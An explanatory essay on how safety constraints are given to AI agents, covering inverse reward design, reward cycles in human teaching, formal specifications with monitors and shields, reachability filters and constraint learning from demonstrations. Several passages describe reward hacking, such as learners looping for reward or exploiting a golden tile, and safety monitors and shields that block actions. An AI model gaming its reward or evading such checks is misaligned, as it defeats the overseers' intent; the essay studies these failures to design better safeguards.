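The full experiment used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. The researchers compared how often the robot entered lava when it used inverse reward design and when it took the stated reward literally.

| Condition | What the robot could sense | Result of inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
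| Side effects | A ready-made indicator for each terrain, including lava | Avoided the lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava | Entered the deceptive cells less often |
| Raw observations | 50 measurements per cell, none of them a lava indicator | Avoided the lava |
| Classifier | The output of a program that sorts every cell into dirt, grass or target | Entered lava more often than with raw observations |

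In the reward-hacking condition, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Both sensors had been accurate in training, so a reward based on either one would have worked equally well there. The cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors agreed on.

The raw-observation condition matters most for safety costs, because designers rarely have an indicator for a hazard they haven't thought of. Alice's reward was a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. Many other formulas fit those examples equally well but give very different values for a lava cell. A robot that considers them all can detect that lava's value is uncertain, even without an indicator for lava.

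The classifier removed much of this advantage. It had to label lava as dirt, grass or target, so the robot reasoned from wrong labels and could not easily recover the information the classifier had discarded. The literal robot also did worse in this condition, because there was a fair chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell as the target.

### What the inference depends on

Alice's omission is harmless only if the robot knows which environments she had in mind. Suppose it wrongly believes that her training map contained the straight route across lava. Her reward would have sent the robot along that route, so the robot takes her decision to keep that reward as evidence that she doesn't mind lava. With the numbers above, the probability that lava is worth −10 falls from a third to about 0.3%, and the robot will probably drive into the lava.

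The prior has to include something close to the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards that are weighted sums of features. They point out that if the robot received each terrain as a red, green and blue colour value, probably no weighted sum would represent what Alice wants. Her errors are also independent in the model, whereas a real designer may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

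Caution also has a downside, and the prior largely determines how big it is. If the worst value the robot considers for lava were −4, the straight route would have a worst case of −7 and the robot would cross the lava. If it were −100, the robot would accept a detour of up to 102 cells of dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

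The same difficulty arises with the vase and the pillar. Several rules fit their costs, from avoiding all contact to avoiding only those two shapes. A robot that plans for the worst case among these rules will avoid both an aquarium and a cushion. That is safer than driving into the aquarium, but the robot still can't tell which of the two it needs to avoid, and a house contains many things that were absent from training.

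One remedy is for the agent to ask the designer about her preferences. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-booking agent whose designer, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design can infer only that she thought the nonstop flight was best, not how she would rank the others. So the agent offers her two reward functions, one that would choose a $6 overnight flight and one that would choose an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the agent learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

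In simulations, an agent that asked Alice to choose from small sets of reward functions made better decisions in new environments than one using ordinary inverse reward design, after as few as five questions. A program generated Alice's answers using the same model of her that the agent assumed. Real people may answer inconsistently, so they would be a harder test.

These questions still concern a single training environment. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the agent also collects environments it meets in use and asks about those to learn about new features. Until it has the answers, it plans for the worst case or subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Liampas reports that the agent adapted quickly to unknown features in small grid worlds, but that its cautious planning also made it pass up good outcomes, a problem he calls "blindness to success". The approach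 also assumes that a person is available and that the agent can wait for the answers.

### How people use rewards and punishments

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose the number for a purpose. Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people who reward and punish a learner expect it to maximise the rewards or to interpret them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, using a virtual dog called Fido on a grid of nine tiles. Fido starts at the bottom left and should reach the house at the top right by going up twice and right twice, staying on the path and off the four garden tiles.

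An owner who wants to signal which steps are correct might give +1 for each step along the path, −1 for each step in the garden and +1 for leaving it. Fido can then go up, up and right, turn down through the garden, and step left to where he started. That loop earns

$$1 + 1 + 1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 2$$

He can repeat it as often as he likes. Walking straight to the house earns 4 and ends the game, so a dog that wants as much reward as possible should keep circling. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain. More formally, the learner is back in its first state and

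$$f_0 + \gamma f_1 + \dots + \gamma^n f_n > 0$$

where f is the feedback at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the learner puts on later feedback relative to earlier feedback. A dog that treats the feedback as comments on its steps has no such problem. It works out that the owner wants it to follow the path and goes into the house.

In the first set of experiments, people saw isolated steps by 24 different dogs and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Of 39 participants, 36 produced at least one positive reward cycle, even by their own judgement of which treats would make up for which punishments. The loop above earned an average of 1.20. Ho and colleagues then repeated the test with separate physical and verbal scales, in case people treat praise as a message and biscuits as an incentive. The cycles appeared for 36 of 40 people using physical rewards and punishments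 and for 35 of 40 using only words.

But participants didn't all send the same message. About 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the communication theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, perhaps to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the rest. A learner that assumed every teacher was marking each step right or wrong would misread the second group.

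In the second set, the dog improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it received. A teacher using rewards as incentives should have phased out the rewards for intermediate steps once the dog had learned the task. After two perfect days, the loop still earned 0.67 on average. After seven, its total was no longer distinguishable from zero, although people were still rewarding the intermediate steps.

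The third set consisted of three experiments with 180 people each. Each participant trained one of six learning programs, four of which maximised reward and two of which inferred what the teacher wanted. People could generally teach all six to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the inferring programs to enter the house. People also did not reduce the rewards when a program began to exploit them. The programs that were best at maximising reward tended to be the hardest to teach. All six could learn the task, however, from simulated teachers that used rewards as incentives. The pattern was similar when the learner was a virtual child who had to stay off a white carpet.

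A safety cost avoids this trap because it is never negative, so an agent can't gain from it by repeating a loop. But the experiments weaken the idea that an agent stays closest to a person's wishes by taking that person's numbers literally. It is less clear how far this applies to engineers, who usually write a function in advance, run it and correct what goes wrong, whereas these participants were paid online workers reacting one step at a time.

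A learner that only maximises reward also has no reason to keep up a behaviour once the feedback ends. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who keeps writing short, clear sentences after the mentor who praised him for them has stopped reading his work. A student who wanted only the praise would eventually stop. For a robot, this matters mainly if it keeps learning after the designer switches off the cost signal, because a robot with a fixed policy will carry on as before.

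If punishment is a message, it may not need to hurt. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, provided that it communicates. *Punishment*, an earlier version of the research, adds that people sometimes prefer the harmless kind, and that they expect learning to depend on how easily the learner can work out the message. These findings describe what people expect and don't measure how well the punishments work. But they suggest that a cost's size is separate from what it conveys, and a reward-maximising agent responds only to the size.

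An agent can also misinterpret a cost. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, measured what observers conclude when they see an authority punish someone. The same punishment can teach one observer a norm and lead another to doubt the authority's legitimacy, and their model shows how both conclusions can follow from rational inference. An agent's interpretation of a cost similarly depends on what it already believes about the designer.

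### Prices and prohibitions

Even an agent that knows what a cost refers to may not know whether the act is forbidden or permitted at that cost. Cooter (1984) drew this distinction for law in *Prices and Sanctions*. A price is what someone pays to do something permitted, such as parking in a paid space, while a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden, such as blocking a fire exit, though the two sums could be equal.

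Prices and penalties affect behaviour differently. Living Economics' summary of Cooter's article describes a sudden jump in a person's costs on entering the forbidden zone, which a price doesn't create. Suppose a robot gains 4v − v² from moving past a vase at speed v, and the designer wants it to keep to a speed of 1. With no cost on speed, it would choose 2. A price of 2 per unit of speed brings it down to exactly 1, but if the designer mistakenly sets the price at 1, the robot will go at 1.5. The exact size of a flat penalty for exceeding the limit matters less. Speeding gains the robot at most 1, so a penalty of 2 or 20 would keep it at the limit, and the designer's main task is to set the limit correctly.

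If the errand becomes urgent and all the gains are four times as large, speeding is worth an extra 4, and a robot facing a penalty of 2 will speed. A reward-maximiser will accept any finite penalty when the stakes are high enough. A robot that understood the limit as a prohibition would still slow down.

Constrained reinforcement learning can express some of this difference through the budget. With a budget of zero, no amount of reward justifies a violation, whereas a budget of 0.05 vases per trip works more like an allowance. But the cost sample is 1 in both cases, so an agent that has only the samples can't tell which budget applies.

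People face a similar ambiguity, and the best-known evidence comes from day-care centres. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

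| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The first is that parents learned from the fine how lateness would be punished. The contract had said nothing about lateness, so they may have feared that coming late too often would lead to something serious, such as losing their place. Once fined, they concluded that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the fine was removed. The second explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had thought the teacher who stayed behind was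 doing them a favour that they shouldn't abuse. After the fine, they thought she was providing a service they could buy.

The information-based explanation works even if parents are entirely selfish, so the study doesn't show that people ignore incentives. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. On either account, though, parents inferred something from the fine beyond its amount, and it was the opposite of what a manager would want them to infer.

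The effect doesn't seem to be general. In later survey experiments, online respondents who imagined the same situation said a fine would make them less likely to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. These respondents only reported what they would do, so the surveys can't rule out what happened in Haifa, but they make it risky to generalise from ten centres.

When a French city fined late parents, lateness also did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by its financial cost. That fits the idea that the words around a penalty affect what people learn from it, as they do in inoculation prompting, where telling a language model that a fault is acceptable in training changes what it learns from the reward. But the French fine also rose with the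 length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort, so the explanation given to parents may have contributed little to the result.

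## The view that constraints should be formal specifications

The parents in Haifa had to work out for themselves what a 10-shekel fine meant. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs and machines, would rather give an agent a constraint with only one meaning. Many control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft and robots, agree.

A program can check a formal specification against a model of the environment before the agent runs. The resulting guarantee covers every run, whereas a cost budget usually limits only the average cost across runs.

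### One rule as a formula and a monitor

Temporal logic adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). G p means that p holds at every step from now on, F p means that p holds at some step from now on, and X p means that p holds at the next step. p U q, read "p until q", means that q holds at some step and that p holds at every step before it.

Take the rule "do not visit the lava before visiting the water". An obvious translation is ¬lava U water, but this demands too much, because it obliges the robot to reach the water eventually. A robot that stays on the grass for ever would break the formula without breaking the rule. The correct version allows for that robot:

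$$(\neg \text{lava} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{water}) \;\lor\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg \text{lava}$$

This second formula is a safety specification, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines as one where every violation happens by some definite step, after which nothing can repair it. The first formula isn't one, because the robot on the grass violates it but not at any particular step.

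A program can translate any safety specification of this kind into a monitor, a small machine that changes state as it reads each step. The lava rule needs three states:

| Current state | Next cell is grass | Next cell is water | Next cell is lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Free | Violated |
| Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor starts in Waiting. On the path grass, water, grass, lava, it moves through Waiting, Free, Free, Free, so the path is safe. On the path grass, lava, grass, water, it moves through Waiting, Violated, Violated, Violated, so the path is unsafe even though it reaches water later.

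The two paths cross the same cells in a different order. A cost of 1 for each lava cell adds up to 1 on both, and any other set of costs per cell would also give the two paths equal totals. The totals can differ if the agent's state includes the monitor's state and the agent incurs the cost when the monitor first enters Violated. So a scalar cost can enforce the order of events, but only once somebody has written the monitor.

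A formula can also be scored by degree. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) uses a robustness score, which is zero or more if a run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For G (always), the score is the lowest value over the run, and for F (eventually), it is the highest. Suppose the robot must always stay at least half a metre from the vase. If it is 2 metres away for 999 steps and 0.2 metres away for one, its average margin is about 1.5 metres, but its robustness score is −0.3. Like a cost, the score is a single number, but under G, good steps can't make up for a bad one.

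### Shielding

The monitor reacts only once the robot is on the lava. Alshiekh and colleagues use a shield, a safety filter that acts earlier by blocking any action that could make a later violation unavoidable.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre flows out whether the valve is open or not. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, and it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. A program builds the shield from the rules and a model of the tank:

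1. It translates the rules into a monitor, which in this case also has to count the seconds since the valve last moved.
2. It takes a coarse model of how the water level can change under each valve setting. The model may allow changes that never happen in the real tank, but it must not leave out any that do.
3. It combines the two into a game. At each turn the environment picks any observation that the model allows, and the agent then sets the valve. The agent loses if the monitor reaches a violation. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
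4. It finds the states from which the agent can avoid losing for ever. It starts with every state that isn't a violation, removes those from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes.
5. While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of that set.

The finished shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening at 93 leads to 99 at most, while opening at 94 could fill the tank. The number 93 follows from the rules and the model, so the designers never had to write it down. If the tank held only 6 litres, no state would remain after the fourth step, and the designers would learn before building anything that no controller could follow their rules.

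Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation as long as the model covers everything the environment does. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible: it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would risk a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

They tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded agents followed the rules, did at least as well at their tasks as the unshielded ones, and usually learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In one grid world, an unshielded agent given large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top score.

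A shielded agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, though. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the agent still receives the ordinary reward, the agent can keep choosing that action. Penalizing the agent for each corrected action discourages these choices but doesn't guarantee that they disappear, so in this design the shield has to stay on after training.

### Reachability and the point of no return

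Shields of this kind need a finite model. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies similar foresight to quantities that vary continuously, such as position and speed. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, set out the definitions. The designer supplies a function h(s) that is below 0 when the state s is a failure. The states with h(s) < 0 form the failure set. The value function is then

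$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t)$$

V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it does everything it can to avoid failure. If V(s) is below 0, the robot will fail whatever it does. The states where this is true form the backward reachable set, which includes the failure set itself.

Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the robot takes action a. The value function satisfies

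$$V(s) = \min\big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}$$

A program can start with V equal to h and apply this equation repeatedly until the values converge. The safety filter then allows a proposed action if V(f(s, a)) is at least 0. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V.

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a vase and can slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second. Let h be its distance d from the vase, with negative values for positions beyond the point of contact. From a speed of v, the robot needs v²/2 metres to stop, so V = d − v²/2. At 2 metres per second:

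| Distance | h | V | Cost received | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 3 | 1 | 0 | leaves the robot alone |
| 2 m | 2 | 0 | 0 | brakes |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | too late |

When the robot is 1.5 metres from the vase, its cost is still 0 because it has touched nothing. But even with full braking, it will hit the vase one second later at 1 metre per second, and only then will it receive a cost of 1. A filter would have started braking at 2 metres.

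An agent trained on costs can also learn to brake in time, because one of its networks predicts future costs. But that network has to learn from collisions, whereas an engineer can calculate V from the robot's brakes before the first trip.

Reachability also helps with Skalse and Abate's instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Given a plan of the building, a program can find every place from which the robot could still get back and treat all other places as the failure set. The designer only has to state the instruction once, because the program finds the locking door whether it leads to the cellar or the pantry.

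The computation grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, the vase example needs a table of 10,000 entries, while a car described by five variables needs ten billion. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore recommend exact numerical methods only for systems with few variables and known equations of motion. For larger systems they suggest training a neural network to approximate the value function, which reinforcement learning can do even when the equations are unknown. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) reports close agreement between a solution learned this way and the exact one.

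However, an approximation can be wrong, and the proof then no longer applies to the robot. Tabbara and colleagues use a filter that takes the constraint as a sentence. To allow for learning errors, the filter intervenes while the estimated value is still slightly positive.

### Longer rules and running budgets

A rule such as "fetch the key before using the door" requires an agent to do things in order as well as stay out of a failure set. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly state reachability tasks in temporal logic, where each formula has its own score. According to Tabbara and colleagues, Sharpless and colleagues showed in 2026 how to break the value function for such a formula into a network of simpler value functions. Using that result, So and colleagues built filters for whole specifications.

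The first problem was procrastination. Suppose a robot has to reach the water eventually and can always get there in one step. Staying put then scores as highly as going, because the robot could still go on the next step, so it may never go. To prevent this, the robot's own policy aims for the best score in the fewest steps. With the filter, the agent is guaranteed to satisfy the specification if every "until" in the specification has a deadline.

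In one test of formal specifications, a small drone had to reach a worksite within 50 steps, collect a key before passing through any doors, and avoid obstacles. Its original policy simply headed for the worksite and failed. A filter that enforced only obstacle avoidance kept the drone safe but left it stuck, while a filter that enforced the full specification let it complete the task. The drone moved between the cells of a grid, which is much simpler than free flight.

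Another 2026 method starts from a cost budget instead of a formula. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides whatever is left of the budget by the number of steps left:

$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T - t}$$

Here R_t is the remaining budget, T is the length of the run, and τ_t is the largest cost allowed for the next action. A small term, left out here, prevents division by zero. The filter replaces any action whose cost exceeds this limit, and it lowers the limit in dense or fast-changing traffic.

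Suppose the vase robot has a budget of 50 breakages over 1,000 trips, and the cost of the short route is its chance of a breakage, 0.1. The limit for each trip is the remaining budget divided by the number of trips left. It starts at 50/1,000, or 0.05, so the filter blocks the short route. After 500 trips on the long route, the limit reaches 50/500, or 0.1, and the filter allows the short route. If the robot then breaks a vase, the filter blocks the short route again for about ten trips. The robot can't exceed its budget.

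In four simulated driving tasks, the filter cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The baseline was the same agent without the filter, so the result doesn't show whether the method beats training under a cost budget. The guarantee assumes that the filter can estimate the cost of an action correctly and that an acceptable alternative always exists.

### Missing symbols, unreliable sensors and wrong models

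A formula covers only the hazards it has symbols for. "Always, not broken(vase)" does not forbid the robot from breaking an aquarium. Berducci and Grosu mention that realistic driving can involve more than 200 requirements, and even a list that long may have gaps. Some harms are also hard to define. Tabbara and colleagues give the examples of knocking something over indirectly and placing a heavy item on a fragile surface, neither of which is naturally expressed as a distance.

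Defenders can answer that a designer may list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The formula G(dirt ∨ grass ∨ water) keeps the robot off lava even if nobody thought of lava. It also keeps the robot off carpet, so the designer gives up some useful behaviour for safety. A reviewer can at least read either formula and notice that carpet or the aquarium is missing, which is much harder with a trained network.

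But the list of permitted terrain only works if the robot can tell lava from dirt. The classifier in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiment had no label for lava, so a robot using it could drive across lava and still satisfy the formula at every step. The proof concerns the labels, and a learned model usually has to link those labels to things. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave uncertain its mass, its friction or even whether the robot is touching it.

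Alshiekh and colleagues' Seaquest test avoided this difficulty because the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A cost function also depends on detecting harm, but only during training, when a simulator can do it. A monitor, however, needs accurate symbols for as long as the robot operates.

A formal specification may depend on only a few facts about the agent's surroundings. The shield for the simulated car, for example, used only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Engineers can test a sensor for one such fact far more thoroughly than a whole driving policy. This argument works well for distances and water levels but less well for properties such as "fragile" or "harmful".

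Even with perfect sensors, the guarantee holds only if the tank behaves as the model assumes. If a burst of pressure pushed 3 litres per second into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and cause an overflow. The designers could allow for 3 litres per second, and the shield would then block the agent from opening the valve above 90 litres. But it still wouldn't protect against a leak that the model left out. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They consider it unavoidable because blocking unsafe actions requires some knowledge of which actions are unsafe.

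### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach to advanced AI in general. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

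Proponents of formal specifications argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence, because a tester may miss the dangerous case. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

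The paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets rank near the bottom. Handwritten formulas for limited properties rank higher, and logical formulas whose symbols, such as "harm", are learned by neural networks rank higher still. Such a formula would have a symbol for the aquarium, but the proof would then depend on how well the network had learned it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would be very difficult to formalise, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world.

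The critics focused on the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs need complete systems of rules and symbols, which physics, chemistry and biology don't provide, and advised extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

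Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They want the model to include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error of one in a thousand per step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37%. Raising that to 99.9% would require an error of about one in a million per step. Proponents of formal specifications also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a model at least requires writing them down. That is a good reason to build models, but an accurate model of human society would still be hard to build.

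The largest attempt to put the idea into practice has since narrowed. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme under David Dalrymple in 2024, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme was dropping its plan to train specialised AI systems, because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the same skills.

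Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she reports moving £18 million from that work to open-source tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity. Earlier work had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a piloted helicopter.

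Software suits the method because engineers can describe a program far more exactly than they can describe a city. However, a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson, thought better software security would be valuable but was "not really an AI safety agenda". A secure power grid limits the damage a badly behaved AI can do without making the AI behave better. Ammann also expects that, as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

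## The view that constraints should be learned from demonstrations

Much of the case for learning constraints from demonstrations is that people can often follow constraints they couldn't write down. Many people can carry a full tray through a crowded kitchen, for instance, but few could write a specification for doing it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that has to avoid any terrain that would flip it over. An engineer would struggle to define that terrain in a formula, yet an experienced driver steers around it.

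Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the task itself is often easy to state. One line of code can reward a car for a short journey. A human driver who wants a short journey also obeys the traffic rules and looks out for pedestrians, without anyone listing these requirements. Anwar and colleagues therefore write the reward by hand and learn only the constraints from demonstrations.

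In one illustration, an agent earns more the sooner it reaches a goal, and it can get there by either of two bridges. In the real world, a lion occupies the lower, faster bridge. The simulator has no lion, so an agent that trains there takes the lower bridge. If the agent also watches an expert take the slower upper bridge, it can infer that something is wrong with the lower one without ever learning about the lion.

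A demonstration also shows how to finish the job carefully. A robot can obey the rule "never break the vase" by staying in the doorway, but a recording of someone crossing the room shows that she reached the other side and how far from the vase she thought she should stay.

### Working out what a person avoided

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. Like inverse reward design, it treats a person's choices as evidence, but the evidence is her behaviour instead of a reward function she wrote. The learner knows the reward and assumes that the demonstrator usually, though not always, prefers better-paying routes. If C is the set of things that are off limits, the probability that she takes a permitted route ξ is

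$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

Here R(ξ) is the reward for the route, and Z(C) adds up the same exponential over every route that C permits. Any route that breaks a constraint has probability zero. The learner can't change the rewards, so it can make the observed routes more probable only by shrinking Z(C), which means ruling out routes that the person could have taken but didn't. Z(C) shrinks most when the learner rules out the routes with the highest rewards.

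Suppose a woman walks from the door to a desk, and each step costs 1. Walls leave only three routes, and she never turns back. The straight route crosses cells A and B, and a short detour crosses A and C. She always takes the third and longest route, which avoids all three cells.

| Route | Steps | Nothing off limits | B off limits | A off limits | B and C off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (A, B) | 3 | 86.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
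| Short detour (A, C) | 5 | 11.7% | 88.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Long way round | 7 | 1.6% | 11.9% | 100% | 100% |

With nothing off limits, she would take the long way three times running about four times in a million. The algorithm looks for a better explanation as follows:

1. It works out how likely each route is under the constraints found so far, which at first are none.
2. For every cell, action or feature of the environment that appears in no demonstration, it adds up the probability of the routes that contain it. Here A scores 98.4%, B 86.7% and C 11.7%.
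3. It puts the highest scorer, A, off limits.
4. It repeats the process until a further constraint would barely improve the match between the predicted and observed routes.

In this room it stops after A. But perhaps A is bare floor, the vase stands in B and the cat is asleep in C. The long way also has a probability of 100% if both B and C are off limits, or with any set of constraints that includes A. Five sets therefore explain her walks equally well, but they permit different routes when the errand changes. A robot that has learned to avoid only A won't fetch a cup from A, and if it enters B from the far side, it will hit the vase.

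The learner needs another assumption to choose between the sets. Adding constraints never makes the demonstrations less likely, provided that no demonstration breaks them. As Scobee and Sastry note, a learner free to pick any set would therefore forbid everything the person didn't do. Their remedy is to add constraints one at a time and stop early. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes a penalty on the number of constraints. Both remedies would wrongly favour A here, because it has one constraint instead of two.

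The woman may also take the long way because she likes the view. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, which is why these methods generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints. A learner that doesn't know the reward can estimate it with a standard method described in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). The method adjusts the weight on each feature until the predicted routes contain that feature as often as the demonstrated ones do. But the learner could then attribute the detour to a strong dislike of A and infer no prohibition.

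Scobee and Sastry tried their algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It identified several constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so that move would have been rare even without the ban, and its absence was not evidence of one. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, after estimating the reward from walks through the empty space. The algorithm found the middle of the obstacle but missed some of the obstacle's other cells and marked three cells outside it.

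### Learning the constraint with a neural network

A robot that moves smoothly through space has too many states to check one by one. Anwar and colleagues instead train a network ζ(s, a), whose output is close to 1 for a permitted action and close to 0 for a prohibited one. Training alternates between two stages. First, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping 1 − ζ within a very small cost budget. The network then changes in the direction

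$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta\big]$$

This raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where only the agent goes. Once the agent behaves like the expert, the averages cancel. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1 so that the network prohibits as little as possible.

The quantity 1 − ζ is a scalar cost, and the agent learns from it with the same PPO and Lagrange multiplier it would use for a handwritten cost. Demonstrations save the designer from writing the cost function, but the agent still receives only a number, with no reason for it.

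The method worked well on simple tests. On a small racetrack, an agent could earn more by stepping back and forth on one golden tile than by driving round as intended. After seeing an expert complete the lap, the agent completed it too. Two simulated robots, one with 113 numbers describing its state, also learned not to run backwards past a certain point, although running backwards was easier. An adapted imitation-learning method did equally well on these tests.

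The methods performed differently when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned constraints to two other robots, a simple point and a four-legged walker with two disabled legs. With the constraint from their own method, both robots matched an expert. With constraints from the imitation method or a plain classifier, they stayed safe but got less reward than a robot that ignored safety, because those constraints prohibited too much. This is good evidence that a learned constraint can be reused with a different robot and task. However, the boundary was the same as in training, so the experiment didn't involve a new hazard.

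### Demonstrations from several tasks

A second errand can resolve the ambiguity in the room with the vase and the cat. If the woman fetches a cup from A, then A can't be off limits, and only the set containing B and C still explains her detour. Multi-task constraint learning relies on this kind of evidence. It gathers demonstrations of K tasks that share a constraint, trains an agent on each task, and looks for the constraint that best separates the agents from the experts:

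$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^{E}, c)\big]$$

J(π, c) is the total cost that policy π would incur under a candidate constraint c, and the superscript E marks the expert. The agents then train again under the new constraint, and the process repeats.

Qadri and colleagues prove that, with a perfect solver and experts who cover all the safe states, this procedure recovers the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. The tube contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. A competent driver never hits a tree and never gets into a position from which she is bound to hit one, so her demonstrations would look the same whichever of the two sets she was trying to avoid.

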